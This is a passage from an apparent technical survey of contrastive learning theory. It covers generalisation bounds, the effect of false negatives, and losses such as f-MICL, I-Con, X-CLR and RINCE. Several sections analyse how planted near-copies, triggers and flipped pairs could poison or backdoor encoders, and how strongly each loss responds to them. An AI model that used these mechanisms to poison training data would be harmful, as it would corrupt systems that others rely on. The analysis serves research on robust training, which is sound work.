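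The framework also assumes that the later task uses the same latent classes as the unlabelled data. Without this assumption, a pair of samples would have no fixed status as a true or false negative. The latent classes may overlap, so a picture of a dog beside a tree can belong to both "dog" and "tree".

The guarantee covers average performance on two-way tasks, which can be high even when the encoder is weak. In an experiment on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), Arora and colleagues used the labels to form positive pairs, as the theory requires. A classifier on the resulting encoder told two random classes apart 93.2% of the time but picked the right class out of all 100 only 36.9% of the time.

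Finally, the negatives and the training examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Clean training only approximates this condition, and poisoning violates it.

### Do more negatives hurt?

If the penalty grows with $K/C$, too many negatives should harm the encoder. Arora and colleagues drew this conclusion, and in their experiments extra negatives stopped helping after a point. But SimCLR and MoCo work well with far more negatives than the usual test sets have classes.

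Ash, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning*, looked for a compromise. They kept the same assumptions but fixed the later task as classification among all $C$ classes. Their bound multiplies the contrastive loss, less the probability of a collision, by a factor of about

$$\frac{4(C-1)H_{C-1}}{K\,(1-1/C)^{K}}, \qquad H_{C-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{C-1}$$

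The $K$ in the denominator reflects that, with more negatives, the anchor is compared with more of the other classes. The term $(1-1/C)^K$ is the probability that no negative comes from the anchor's class, and it shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows. The factor is smallest when $K$ is close to the number of classes, at about $K=9$ for 10 classes and $K=99$ for 100.

They supported this trade-off with a simulation of 40 classes. One encoder merged the classes in pairs, and another kept all classes apart but spread each one out. The merging encoder had the lower contrastive loss when negatives were few or many, and the separating encoder had the lower loss at intermediate numbers. In their language experiments, accuracy rose with the number of negatives and then fell, and the best number depended on the number of classes. Their vision experiments showed no such trend, and accuracy sometimes hardly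 changed. They suspected that data augmentation, which the theory leaves out, explained the difference.

These arguments rely on upper bounds, and an upper bound can rise while the true loss falls. With ten classes and SimCLR's 1,022 negatives, the factor above is more than $10^{40}$ times its minimum. Almost any loss would satisfy a bound that loose, so we can't use it to predict anything about the encoder.

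Nozawa and Sato (2021), in *Understanding Negative Samples in Instance Discriminative Self-supervised Representation Learning*, traced the problem to how the bound treats an anchor with a collision. With ten classes and 32 negatives, about 97% of anchors have at least one false negative, and in the older analysis these anchors provide almost no information about classification. But they also have negatives from most other classes. Nozawa and Sato therefore replaced the probability of a collision with the probability that the sampled classes include every class at least once, as in the coupon collector's problem. In the same example, this probability is about 72%. As it approaches 1, their bound relates the contrastive loss to the full classification loss plus a separate collision term. Their positives are two views of one image, as in real training. This adds another term to the bound, which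 stayed nearly constant in their experiments.

In this version, the collision term is the average of $\ln(1 + \text{number of false negatives})$, which doesn't depend on the encoder. Nozawa and Sato note that removing false negatives would shrink the term. That would tighten the bound, but it wouldn't prove that the encoder improves.

In their SimCLR runs, too, large numbers of negatives did no harm. Linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.0% with 31 negatives to 87.7% with 511, and on CIFAR-100 from 57.9% with 127 to 59.5% with 1,023. These results are limited evidence, because the learning rate rose along with the number of negatives and may have contributed to the gains. The temperature was also 0.5, at which close false negatives carry little extra weight.

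Bao, Nagano and Nozawa (2021), in *On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses*, found bounds that hold for any number of negatives. They returned to positives drawn independently from the anchor's class and assumed that no embedding is longer than $L$. With equal classes, the loss of the mean classifier then lies between two values:

$$L_{\text{con}} + \ln\frac{CK}{(K+1)^2} - 2\ln\cosh L^2 \;\leq\; L_{\text{sup}} \;\leq\; L_{\text{con}} + \ln\frac{C}{K} + 2\ln\cosh L^2$$

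The distance between the bounds is $4\ln\cosh L^2 + 2\ln(1+1/K)$. It shrinks as the number of negatives $K$ grows, so adding negatives makes the contrastive loss a better guide to classification, and the bounds show no trade-off in doing so. A good encoder is still possible with few negatives, because the best possible classification loss lies within the bounds at every $K$.

The remaining distance depends strongly on temperature. Dividing dot products by $\tau$ is equivalent to giving every vector a squared length of $L^2 = 1/\tau$. The following calculation applies their upper bound to ten equal classes and 1,022 negatives, using the lowest contrastive loss possible under their formulas.

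| Temperature | Lowest upper bound on the classification loss | Loss from giving all ten classes equal probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 18.6 | 2.3 |

At a temperature of 1, the theorem guarantees a result better than guessing. At 0.5 it no longer does, and at 0.1 it guarantees almost nothing. The guarantee is therefore weakest at low temperatures, where false negatives have the strongest effect.

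Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath (2022), in *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?*, avoided loose bounds by working out the best possible encoder. They assumed latent classes that do not overlap. They proved that, for any encoder, moving a whole class to the position of one randomly chosen member never raises the contrastive loss on average over the choice of member. Repeating this for every class puts each class on a single point. If the classes are also equally common, the best arrangement of these points is a regular simplex, in which the dot product between any two points is $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. This arrangement is the same for every number of negatives, so in this setting extra negatives cannot harm the best encoder.

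For classes of unequal size, they conjectured that more negatives still do no harm. They simulated 28 sets of class frequencies, and in 22 of them the classification loss fell steadily as negatives increased. In the other six, the loss sometimes rose, which they attributed to numerical error.

False negatives are harmless here because any two images of the same class can form a positive pair, which real views of a single image cannot provide. Two random dog images can be a positive pair, so placing all dogs together lowers the loss. Once their embeddings coincide, a false negative adds only a constant to the loss, and its gradient with respect to the network's raw output is zero. The experiments also paired any two images with the same label, without cropping or other changes. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose steadily as the number of negatives increased from one to 512, but real networks did not reach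 the predicted optimum. On CIFAR-100, a typical embedding was about 42° from its class average.

| Work | Effect of more negatives | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | The bound gets worse | Positives are independent samples of one class |
| Ash and colleagues | The bound is best near $K = C$ | The same |
| Nozawa and Sato | The bound stays useful as $K$ grows | Positives are views of one image; $K + 1 \geq C$ |
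| Bao and colleagues | The bounds get closer together | Positives as in the first row; vectors of limited length |
| Awasthi and colleagues | The best encoder stays the same | Positives as in the first row; separate, equally common classes; perfect training |

The later results refute the claim that collisions must harm an encoder once negatives outnumber classes, but they do not prove that false negatives are harmless in practice. Awasthi and colleagues list imperfect optimisation, limited networks, finite data and different positive pairs as possible reasons for harm. They also note that the reported drops in performance from too many negatives were only 1 to 2 percentage points.

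### Bounds from 2026

Finite samples raise a second issue: how far the loss on the training data can lie from the loss on the whole population. Older bounds on this gap also grew with the number of negatives. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, proved bounds that shrink instead. For $n$ anchors and $m$ negatives, the gap is of order

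$$\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \quad \text{(supervised)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \quad \text{(self-supervised)}$$

In the supervised case, labels ensure that all negatives are true negatives, and each anchor gets its own set. In the self-supervised case, all anchors share one set drawn from all the data. This proof gives a slower rate for the self-supervised case because sharing negatives makes the terms of the loss depend on each other. Quadrupling the number of negatives cuts the first term of the bound to a quarter in the supervised case but only to a half in the self-supervised case. In both cases the $1/\sqrt n$ term eventually dominates, and then only more anchors help.

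The self-supervised result concerns a population loss that counts same-class samples as negatives. Adding negatives therefore brings training closer to that loss rather than to the ideal loss, in which every negative comes from another class. The rates are informative, but the constants are too large for the bound to give a usable number for a low-temperature encoder. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the bound on the $1/\sqrt m$ term includes a factor of $e^{4/\tau}$, about $2 \times 10^{17}$ at a temperature of 0.1.

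Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning*, dropped the assumption that positives are independent samples of a class. They keep same-class negatives in the analysis and add a term for what real views fail to supply:

$$L_{\text{sup}}(f) \leq L_{\text{con}}(f) + \lambda\,\text{Disc}(f), \qquad \text{Disc}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left\lVert \bar f(x) - \mu_{c(x)} \right\rVert$$

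Here $\bar f(x)$ is the average embedding of the positives of $x$, $\mu_{c(x)}$ is the average embedding of the class of $x$, and $\lambda$ limits how fast the loss can change with the positive's embedding. Training the encoder on finite data adds a sampling error. The internal discrepancy $\text{Disc}(f)$ is zero under the older assumption, because $\bar f(x)$ then equals $\mu_{c(x)}$. With real views, it is at most the distance between views plus the spread within classes.

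They also proved that the extra term is necessary, because a low contrastive loss alone does not guarantee that the mean classifier can tell classes apart. In their example, each positive is identical to its anchor, and the encoder's contrastive loss is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. But every class has an average embedding of zero, so the mean classifier cannot distinguish between any of them.

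Same-class negatives enter this bound through the supervised loss on the left, which compares the correct class with $K$ randomly drawn classes, sometimes including itself. These self-comparisons add an amount to the loss that no encoder can remove, about 4.6 for ten equal classes and 1,022 negatives. To bound the error rate, Wang and colleagues subtract this amount from the loss and divide by the smallest extra loss a mistake can cause. That divisor is about 0.69 in this example, so the bound is below 100% only if the loss left after the subtraction is less than 0.69.

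Class imbalance weakens the guarantee. Suppose the largest class makes up 50% of the data and the smallest 1%. Mistaking a member of the largest class for the smallest then adds little to the loss, because the smallest class rarely appears among the negatives. The divisor falls by a factor of about 35, to about 0.02. A few planted images also add most to the count of false negatives when the class is rare.

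But same-class negatives can help when classes are unequal in size. As $K$ grows, the supervised loss in this bound approaches the balanced softmax loss, which was designed for models trained on imbalanced classes and then used on a different class mix. Samples from a large class have many same-class negatives, and the constant these add to the loss reduces that class's influence on training. Wang and colleagues tested this with labelled data in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. On CIFAR-10, ordinary cross-entropy reached 66.2% accuracy, their loss with 2,000 negatives reached 75.9%, and balanced softmax reached 76.1%. These runs trained classifiers with labels, so they support the mathematics but don't measure the benefit in self-supervised training. The result also covers only shifts in class frequency, so it doesn't apply when a poisoner changes what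 the samples look like.

### Where a poisoner breaks the assumptions

Negatives are not independent even when the training data is clean. With 1,022 independent negatives and 1,000 equally sized classes, about 36% of anchors would have no false negatives, compared with roughly 60% in a SimCLR batch. Li and colleagues acknowledge that one anchor's negative may be another's positive, and they leave more realistic assumptions to future work.

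Poisoning changes the training distribution. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the training set comes from a distribution the attacker chooses. If the samples are still independent, the theorems apply to the mixture of clean and planted data. An encoder can do well on that mixture and still place every triggered image in the wrong class because, under the theorems, the planted pairs are part of what it should learn. If the attacker crafts near-copies of particular training images, the samples are no longer independent, and the theorems do not apply even to the mixture.

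InfoNCE itself gives a crude limit on the damage done through negatives. For unit vectors, each negative contributes between $e^{-1/\tau}$ and $e^{1/\tau}$ to the sum in the denominator. Replacing a share $\eta$ of an anchor's negatives therefore changes that anchor's loss, for any fixed encoder, by at most

$$\ln\left[1 + \eta\left(e^{2/\tau} - 1\right)\right]$$

At $\eta = 0.5\%$, this limit is 0.24 at a temperature of 0.5 and 14.7 at 0.1. A constant encoder's loss with 1,022 negatives is 6.9, so the limit is meaningful only at the higher temperature. The calculation ignores poisoned anchors and their positive pairs.

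### An adversary who rewrites comparisons

*Contrastive Learning with Nasty Noise* (Zhao, 2025) models an adversary directly, but for a simpler learner that has no softmax, temperature or batch. Each training example contains three items, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and a label for whether $y$ or $z$ is closer to $x$. The learner has to find a distance function that gives the right answer on new comparisons, and its error is the share it gets wrong.

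"Nasty noise" is a standard model of a very powerful attacker, who knows the learning algorithm, the true distance function, the data distribution and the whole sample. The attacker chooses which comparisons to corrupt and replaces them with anything they like. The number of comparisons they may replace is random and averages a fraction $\eta$ of the sample.

Zhao first proved that if an adversary may corrupt a share $\eta$ of the comparisons, no algorithm can reliably achieve an error below $2\eta$. The proof uses two distance functions that agree on a comparison A, which occurs with probability $1-2\eta$, and disagree on a comparison B, which occurs with probability $2\eta$. The adversary flips the label of B half the time, which corrupts a share $\eta$ of all comparisons. B then appears with each label equally often, so the data are the same whichever distance function is true. The learner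 can only guess between the two, and a wrong guess gives an error of $2\eta$. With 1% of comparisons corrupted, the limit is 2%, and more data doesn't lower it.

An error slightly above the limit, $2\eta + \Delta$, is possible but expensive. For small $\Delta$ it takes a number of comparisons of order at least

$$\frac{\eta}{\Delta^2}$$

The proof changes the example slightly by giving comparison B probability $2\eta + \Delta$. After the adversary uses the full budget, B appears with its true label with probability $\eta + \Delta$ and with the false one with probability $\eta$. The learner has to determine which label is more common. In $n$ comparisons, the true label leads by about $n\Delta$ on average, but the lead varies by about $\sqrt{2\eta n}$ by chance. The lead is therefore distinguishable from chance only when $n$ is at least of order $\eta/\Delta^2$. Using the proof's constants,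 if the noise rate $\eta$ is 1% and $\Delta$ is 0.05%, any learner with fewer than about 18,000 comparisons fails with a probability above 1/342.

Upper bounds show that a learner can get this close to the limit. Up to a constant, $(V + \ln(1/\delta))/\Delta^2$ comparisons are enough, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the distance functions can produce. The learner picks the distance function that contradicts the fewest comparisons. The true function contradicts only the corrupted ones, a share of about $\eta$, so the chosen function contradicts no more than that. In the worst case, the chosen function fits every corrupted comparison, which makes it wrong about their original labels, and is also wrong on an equal share of clean comparisons, for a total error of about $2\eta$.

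For $N$ items with Euclidean distances in $d$ dimensions, $V$ is at most of order $Nd$ when $d$ is smaller than $N$. The corresponding lower bound on the number of samples is of order $\eta/\Delta^2 + Nd/\Delta$. The upper and lower bounds therefore don't determine how fast the required number of samples grows for large datasets as $\Delta$ shrinks. Zhao also gives a bound for learning with $K$ negatives, but without an adversary.

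These theorems have little bearing on false negatives. In a clean sample every label is correct, so $\eta$ counts only tampering, whereas false negatives occur in self-supervised training even without an attacker. The impossibility proof requires only two hypotheses that disagree somewhere, and would work equally well for ordinary classification. The adversary's main tool, a flipped label, is more like a false positive pair, such as an image with a wrong caption in CLIP's training data. Someone who only adds images to a SimCLR training set cannot flip a label, because the training code always takes the positive from the anchor's own image.

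The poisoning rate $\eta$ also depends on what counts as one example. If attackers plant 0.1% of the images and each example compares an anchor, its own second view and one other image, about 0.2% of examples contain a planted image. If each example instead includes all the negatives from a SimCLR batch of 512 images, about 40% do. Setting $\eta$ to 40% gives an error limit of 80%, which is useless as a guarantee. It also overstates the attacker's power, since a planted negative changes only one entry in an example, while the nasty adversary could rewrite the whole example. The upper bounds also do not carry over to InfoNCE training, because it minimises a smooth loss that gives extra weight to hard negatives, not the number of comparisons the encoder contradicts.

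Even where the guarantee applies, it limits only the average error. At a noise rate of 0.2%, up to 0.4% of comparisons may be wrong. With 1,000 equally common classes, each class supplies the anchor in 0.1% of comparisons, so an encoder could get every comparison anchored in one class wrong and still satisfy the bound.

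## Losses that generalise InfoNCE and how they weight negatives

The bounds above concern InfoNCE and closely related losses. Other researchers have changed the loss itself, usually to train more accurate encoders on clean data. These changes also alter how strongly training pushes the anchor and a similar negative apart, so they could weaken or strengthen the effect of a planted negative.

### InfoNCE as a bound on mutual information

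The mutual information between two views has the formula

$$I(x;y) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\left[\log r(x,y)\right], \qquad r(x,y) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The density ratio $r$ is how many times more often two views occur as a positive pair than they would by chance. The average of $\log r$ over true pairs is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of true pairs is from that of random pairs.

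Suppose an encoder's exponentiated scores are proportional to $r$, which is optimal for InfoNCE, and that there are $N$ candidates, one positive and $N-1$ negatives. The ratio averages 1 over random pairs, so the negatives add about $N-1$ to the denominator. The loss for an anchor is then about $\log N - \log r_+$, where $r_+$ is the positive's ratio and $N$ is much larger than $r_+$. Averaged over anchors, this comes to $\log N - I$. For encoders in general, van den Oord and colleagues gave the bound

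$$I(x;y) \geq \log N - L_N$$

where $L_N$ is the InfoNCE loss.

The loss cannot be negative, so the bound never exceeds $\log N$. For a SimCLR batch of 512 images, that limit is about 10 bits, while identifying one of ten equally common classes takes only 3.3 bits. An encoder can raise the bound above 3.3 bits only by telling images of the same class apart, so the mutual-information objective rewards pushing false negatives away.

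Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, proved that InfoNCE falls short of the true divergence at every finite $N$. If the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE gives at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 bits with 64. They added the option "none of the candidates is the partner" to the multiple-choice test, which made the estimates of mutual information much more accurate but did not improve the encoder on later tasks. They concluded that contrastive learning works because the encoder learns the structure of the density ratio, regardless of how accurately the loss measures mutual information. If so, there is no strong reason to keep the KL divergence.

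### f-MICL: other divergences

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *f-MICL*, replaced it with the wider family of f-divergences. Each member is defined by a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, which gives its own version of mutual information:

$$I_f(x;y) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\left[f(r(x,y))\right]$$

Choosing $f(u) = u\log u$ recovers the ordinary version. As with InfoNCE, training maximises a lower bound. For any score function $T$,

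$$I_f(x;y) \geq \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\left[T(x,y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\left[f^*(T(x,y))\right], \qquad f^*(t) = \sup_u\left(ut - f(u)\right)$$

The first average runs over positive pairs and the second over random pairs, which serve as negatives. The best choice of $T$ is $f'(r)$, but nobody knows $r$ for real images. Lu and colleagues assumed that it depends on the distance between the two embeddings through a Gaussian kernel:

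$$u = \mu \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert g(x)-g(y)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the encoder, $\mu$ is a constant, and $\sigma^2$ acts like InfoNCE's temperature. They call the score $f'(u)$ the f-Gaussian similarity. To check the assumption, they estimated the density of SimCLR's embeddings on CIFAR-10 and found that the log density fell roughly linearly as the squared distance between two views grew.

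With this score, training maximises the average of $f'(u)$ over positives minus the average of $f^*(f'(u))$ over negatives. The derivative of the first term with respect to $u$ is $f''(u)$. The derivative of the second is $u f''(u)$, because the derivative of $f^*$ is the inverse function of $f'$. For a comparison with InfoNCE we need the effect per unit of cosine similarity, which multiplies both by $u/\sigma^2$. Leaving out the common factor $1/\sigma^2$ gives these weights:

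| Divergence | $f(u)$ | Pull on a positive | Push on a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $u\log u$ | $1$ | $u$ |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $(u-1)^2$ | $2u$ | $2u^2$ |
| Jensen-Shannon | $u\log u - (u+1)\log\frac{1+u}{2}$ | $\frac{1}{1+u}$ | $\frac{u}{1+u}$ |
| Reverse KL | $-\log u$ | $\frac{1}{u}$ | $1$ |

The next table compares the push on two negatives, a close one with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the anchor and a distant one with a similarity of 0. Each entry is the push on the close negative divided by the push on the distant one, with the kernel scaled so that $u = 1$ for identical vectors.

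| Divergence | $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ | $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 6 | 8,100 |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | 37 | 66 million |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.8 | 5,900 |

The KL version ranks negatives as InfoNCE does at the same temperature. Pearson squares the ratio, which helps an attacker who plants near-copies. Jensen-Shannon reduces the ratio, but only slightly at this scale. Its repulsion of negatives levels off when $u$ is well above 1, which requires a large $\mu$.

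For every choice of $f$, including each row of the first table, the push on a negative is $u$ times the pull on a positive at the same similarity. A loss that flattens the push on close negatives must therefore pull relatively harder on positives that lie far apart, such as a crop showing a trigger and a crop showing a truck. Jensen-Shannon weakens the push on near-copies and strengthens the pull on false positives, and Pearson does the reverse.

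f-MICL also lacks InfoNCE's softmax, in which one near-copy can take most of the total push. Instead, each negative contributes separately to an average, which Lu and colleagues multiplied by a weight of 40 in their vision experiments. This weight also absorbs the constant $\mu$. With $u$ at most 1 and the 511 negatives of their CIFAR-10 batches, a single negative can push with at most $40/511$, or 8%, of the pull on an equally similar positive. Five near-copies could still reach 39%.

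Their experiments compared losses using the same networks and data. The first three rows below show linear-probe accuracy. STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. In the last row, the encoder was trained on sentences from English Wikipedia, and the score is 100 times the correlation between its similarities and human ratings for pairs of sentences.

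| Data | SimCLR | MoCo | f-MICL, KL | f-MICL, Jensen-Shannon | f-MICL, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 90.6 | 89.7 | 89.4 |
| STL-10 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 30.6 | 35.7 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 43.5 |
| Wikipedia | 77.4 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 77.6 |

On ImageNet, the Jensen-Shannon version beat MoCo v3, a later version of MoCo that uses InfoNCE, by 2.1 percentage points. The choice of divergence explains little of the large gain on TinyImageNet, because Wang and Isola's alignment and uniformity loss, a form of the KL version, already reached 41.2% there. The best divergence differed between datasets, and Lu and colleagues recommend choosing it with a validation set. These results don't suggest that a weaker push on close negatives is generally better or worse for accuracy.

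The f-Gaussian similarity beat cosine similarity on CIFAR-10 for all six divergences tested. The margin was 0.7 points for KL and 1.6 points for both Jensen-Shannon and Pearson. With the Vincze-Le Cam divergence, the classifier reached 89.1% accuracy using f-Gaussian similarity but only 10%, the level of random guessing, using cosine similarity.

The choice of similarity also matters for poisoning. If $u$ is the cosine, the Pearson version becomes the spectral contrastive loss, whose push on a negative grows in proportion to the cosine instead of exponentially. With 1,022 negatives, the push on a near-copy with cosine 0.9 would be less than a thousandth of the pull on the positive.

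Reverse KL pushes equally on all negatives, so a crafted negative would have no more effect if it were close to the anchor. But encoders trained with it collapsed to a constant output. Lu and colleagues proved that the negative term spreads a batch evenly over the sphere if a certain function of distance is strictly convex, and reverse KL does not meet this condition. Its pull on positives also grows without limit as they move apart, which may have contributed to the collapse. Wang and Liu's version of InfoNCE, which also pushes equally on all negatives, did not collapse but was less accurate than the ordinary loss.

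### I-Con: matching two neighbour distributions

Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, showed that more than 23 methods minimise the same kind of loss. For each sample $i$, a target distribution $t(j|i)$ states how likely every other sample $j$ is to be its neighbour, and the encoder produces its own distribution $p(j|i)$. The loss is the KL divergence between the two, summed over samples:

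$$L = \sum_i \sum_j t(j|i)\log\frac{t(j|i)}{p(j|i)}$$

In SimCLR, $p$ is the softmax over similarities, and $t$ puts all its probability on the other view of the same image. Spreading $t$ over all images with the anchor's label gives the supervised contrastive loss. Other choices give k-means clustering or ordinary classification.

In this form, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of sample $j$ is $(p_j - t_j)/\tau$, so training pushes a sample away if its softmax share $p_j$ exceeds its target $t_j$ and pulls it closer if the share is below the target. InfoNCE gives every negative a target of zero, regardless of its content.

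To allow for false negatives, Alshammari and colleagues mix the target with a uniform distribution over the $N$ candidates:

$$\tilde t(j|i) = (1-\alpha)\,t(j|i) + \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

*Debiased Contrastive Learning* corrects the softmax instead, so the encoder's output is no longer a true probability distribution. The uniform mixture avoids this, but it gives every negative the same small target. In the earlier worked example, at a temperature of 0.1, the crafted near-copy holds 47% of the softmax. With $\alpha = 0.4$ its target is 0.04%, so the push on it hardly changes. The positive's target falls from 100% to 60%, which cuts the pull on it by about three quarters, so the near-copy becomes stronger relative to the positive.

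The main experiment trained a linear classifier to group ImageNet's photographs into 1,000 clusters without labels, using frozen features from DINO, a vision model also trained without labels. Clusters were then matched to classes in the way that gave the highest accuracy. With the medium-sized DINO model, 64.8% of images were assigned to the right class, compared with 58.6% for the best earlier method. Debiasing accounted for little of this gain. Adding it to the paper's own baseline raised accuracy from 63.0% to 63.7% with the medium model, from 55.5% to 57.3% with the small one, and from 65.7% to 66.9% with the large one.

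They also tested debiasing in contrastive training. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.5% with $\alpha = 0.2$. The accuracy of t-SimCLR, a variant that replaces the Gaussian kernel with the heavier-tailed Student's t-distribution, rose from 91.0% to 92.9% with $\alpha = 0.6$. Stronger debiasing sometimes reduced accuracy. With $\alpha = 0.6$, SimCLR's nearest-neighbour accuracy fell from 40.3% to 29.8% when they applied the CIFAR-10 encoder to CIFAR-100.

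The change of kernel may matter more than debiasing for a crafted negative. With vectors of length 1 and the two degrees of freedom used in these tests, a negative at a similarity of 0.9 would have only about 2.5 times the softmax share of a negative at a similarity of 0. The gap between SimCLR and t-SimCLR exaggerates the benefit for accuracy, because SimCLR did unusually badly in these tests. Lu and colleagues' SimCLR reached 89.7% on the same dataset with a smaller network.

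A second form of debiasing treats each image's nearest neighbours, and their neighbours, as positives. A near-copy of an image could then be pulled towards it instead of pushed away. In the clustering experiment, using the three nearest neighbours raised accuracy by up to 1.2 points, and including their neighbours added up to about 1.7 more, depending on the model. But Alshammari and colleagues computed the neighbours from DINO's features, so the correction relied on an encoder that was already good.

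*Beyond I-Con* (Shone, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two distributions but changes the divergence between them. With InfoNCE's target, which puts all its probability on one positive, any f-divergence depends only on the positive's softmax share $p_+$. Total variation, for example, becomes $1 - p_+$. Its gradient is InfoNCE's gradient multiplied by $p_+$, so the anchor's overall update is smaller, but each negative contributes the same fraction of the repulsion. In f-MICL, by contrast, changing $f$ changes the relative weights of the negatives.

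The factor $p_+$ helps by shrinking the gradient for anchors that have false negatives or a false positive. In the worked example, ten near-copies reduce the positive's share to 9%, and total variation then shrinks the gradient for that anchor by 91%. For a false positive pair with a share of one in 1,023, the gradient almost vanishes. But a correct positive that the encoder has not yet learned to match also has a low share, so its gradient shrinks too. In supervised contrastive training on CIFAR-10, where the target covers a whole class, total variation reached only 83.2%, against 90.0% for KL. Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distance, which are also bounded, reached 90.8% and 90.5%. In clustering, total variation raised the accuracy of the large DINO model from 67.5% to 68.4% but lowered that of the small one from 57.8% to 55.9%.

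### X-CLR: graded targets

A uniform allowance cannot distinguish a second dog from a ship. Sobal, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *X-Sample Contrastive Loss*, drew the target from the images' captions. In their method, X-CLR, a trained text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the cosine similarity $G_{ij}$ between two caption vectors determines the target:

$$t(j|i) = \frac{e^{G_{ij}/\tau_s}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{G_{ik}/\tau_s}}, \qquad L_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} t(j|i)\log p(j|i)$$

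The captions' temperature $\tau_s$ is separate from the images' temperature $\tau$. As $\tau_s$ falls towards zero, only samples with identical captions keep a positive target, and if all captions differ, the loss becomes SimCLR's. Setting $\tau_s$ to 0.1 worked best on ImageNet, and high values made training unstable.

Suppose the near-copy in the worked example has the same caption as the anchor and all other captions have a similarity of 0.3. With $\tau_s = 0.1$, the positive and the near-copy each get a target of 34%. Because these targets are equal, minimising the loss does not require separating the near-copy from the anchor while keeping the positive close. If a same-class image lies further away and its share is below its target, the loss pulls it closer.

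On ImageNet, Sobal and colleagues made the captions from class names, as in "a photo of a" followed by the class. X-CLR reached 75.6% in linear-probe accuracy, against 63.4% for SimCLR and 74.3% for the supervised contrastive loss. The last comparison is the fairer one, because X-CLR's captions contained the labels. The gains over SimCLR were much smaller with real web captions:

| Training data | SimCLR | CLIP | X-CLR |
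|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million captioned images | 57.0% | 41.0% | 58.2% |
| 12 million captioned images | 58.9% | 58.8% | 59.4% |

The method depends heavily on where the similarities come from. On ImageNet, replacing the sentence encoder with one based on the language model Llama 2 cut accuracy from 75.6% to 40.9%. Random similarities between pairs of classes still gave 74.5%, while random similarities between individual images gave 0.1%. The benefit on ImageNet therefore seems to come more from treating the members of each class consistently than from knowing which classes are alike, such as cats and dogs.

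Graded targets can also improve an existing encoder. Ten epochs of further training with X-CLR raised a SimCLR encoder's ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 66.5%.

### RINCE: a loss for false positives

The losses so far trust the positive pair. Chuang, Hjelm and colleagues, in *Robust Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views*, started from the opposite problem, false positives, such as a video and a soundtrack dubbed over it. Their loss, RINCE (Robust InfoNCE), is

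$$L = -\frac{e^{\gamma s_+/\tau}}{\gamma} + \frac{(\lambda Z)^{\gamma}}{\gamma}$$

where $Z$ is the InfoNCE denominator and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ lie between 0 and 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the gradient becomes that of InfoNCE. At $\gamma = 1$, the loss is symmetric: the penalties for calling a pair positive and for calling it negative add up to a constant. Earlier work on classification showed that symmetric losses tolerate random label errors as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, and RINCE carries this idea over to pairs.

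Differentiating gives the push on negative $j$ and the pull on the positive:

$$\frac{(\lambda Z)^{\gamma}\,p_j}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{e^{\gamma s_+/\tau} - (\lambda Z)^{\gamma}\,p_+}{\tau}$$

InfoNCE pulls hardest on positives that lie far apart, whereas RINCE with a large $\gamma$ pulls hardest on those that are already similar. With a temperature of 0.1 and 1,022 negatives whose similarities are near 0, InfoNCE pulls about nine times as hard on a false positive with a similarity of 0 as on a good positive with a similarity of 0.9. Under the same conditions and with the RINCE paper's setting of $\lambda = 0.01$, RINCE pulls on both almost equally at $\gamma = 0.1$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it pulls on the false positive about 1% as hard as on the good one.

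Chuang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by cropping images to a fifth of their size with a chosen probability, so that many pairs shared no content. At a probability of 40%, InfoNCE's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 87.3%, while RINCE with $\gamma = 1$ reached 89.0%. In supervised contrastive training, they swapped labels between similar classes, such as cat and dog. When they flipped labels with a probability of 40% (a noise setting of 0.8), InfoNCE's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.1%, while RINCE reached 91.6%.

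RINCE's gains were smaller without added noise. It raised SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy from 69.3% to 70.0% and MoCo v3's from 73.8% to 74.2%. For models trained on videos with sound, it raised accuracy from 57.8% to 61.6% on one action-recognition test and from 88.6% to 88.8% on another.

RINCE may help less against a backdoor than against bad crops. It weakens the pull between two views only while the encoder represents them differently. Li and colleagues' periodic trigger appears in both views, so their representations soon match. RINCE would then pull them together more strongly, as it does with a good pair.

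### One crafted negative under each loss

The calculation below applies each loss to the worked example with one near-copy. The temperature, or $\sigma^2$ for f-MICL, is 0.1, and f-MICL has a weight of 40 and a kernel that peaks at 1.

| Loss | Push on the near-copy, relative to the pull on the positive | Near-copy's share of the total push |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 89% | 89% |
| f-MICL, KL | 1.4% | 89% |
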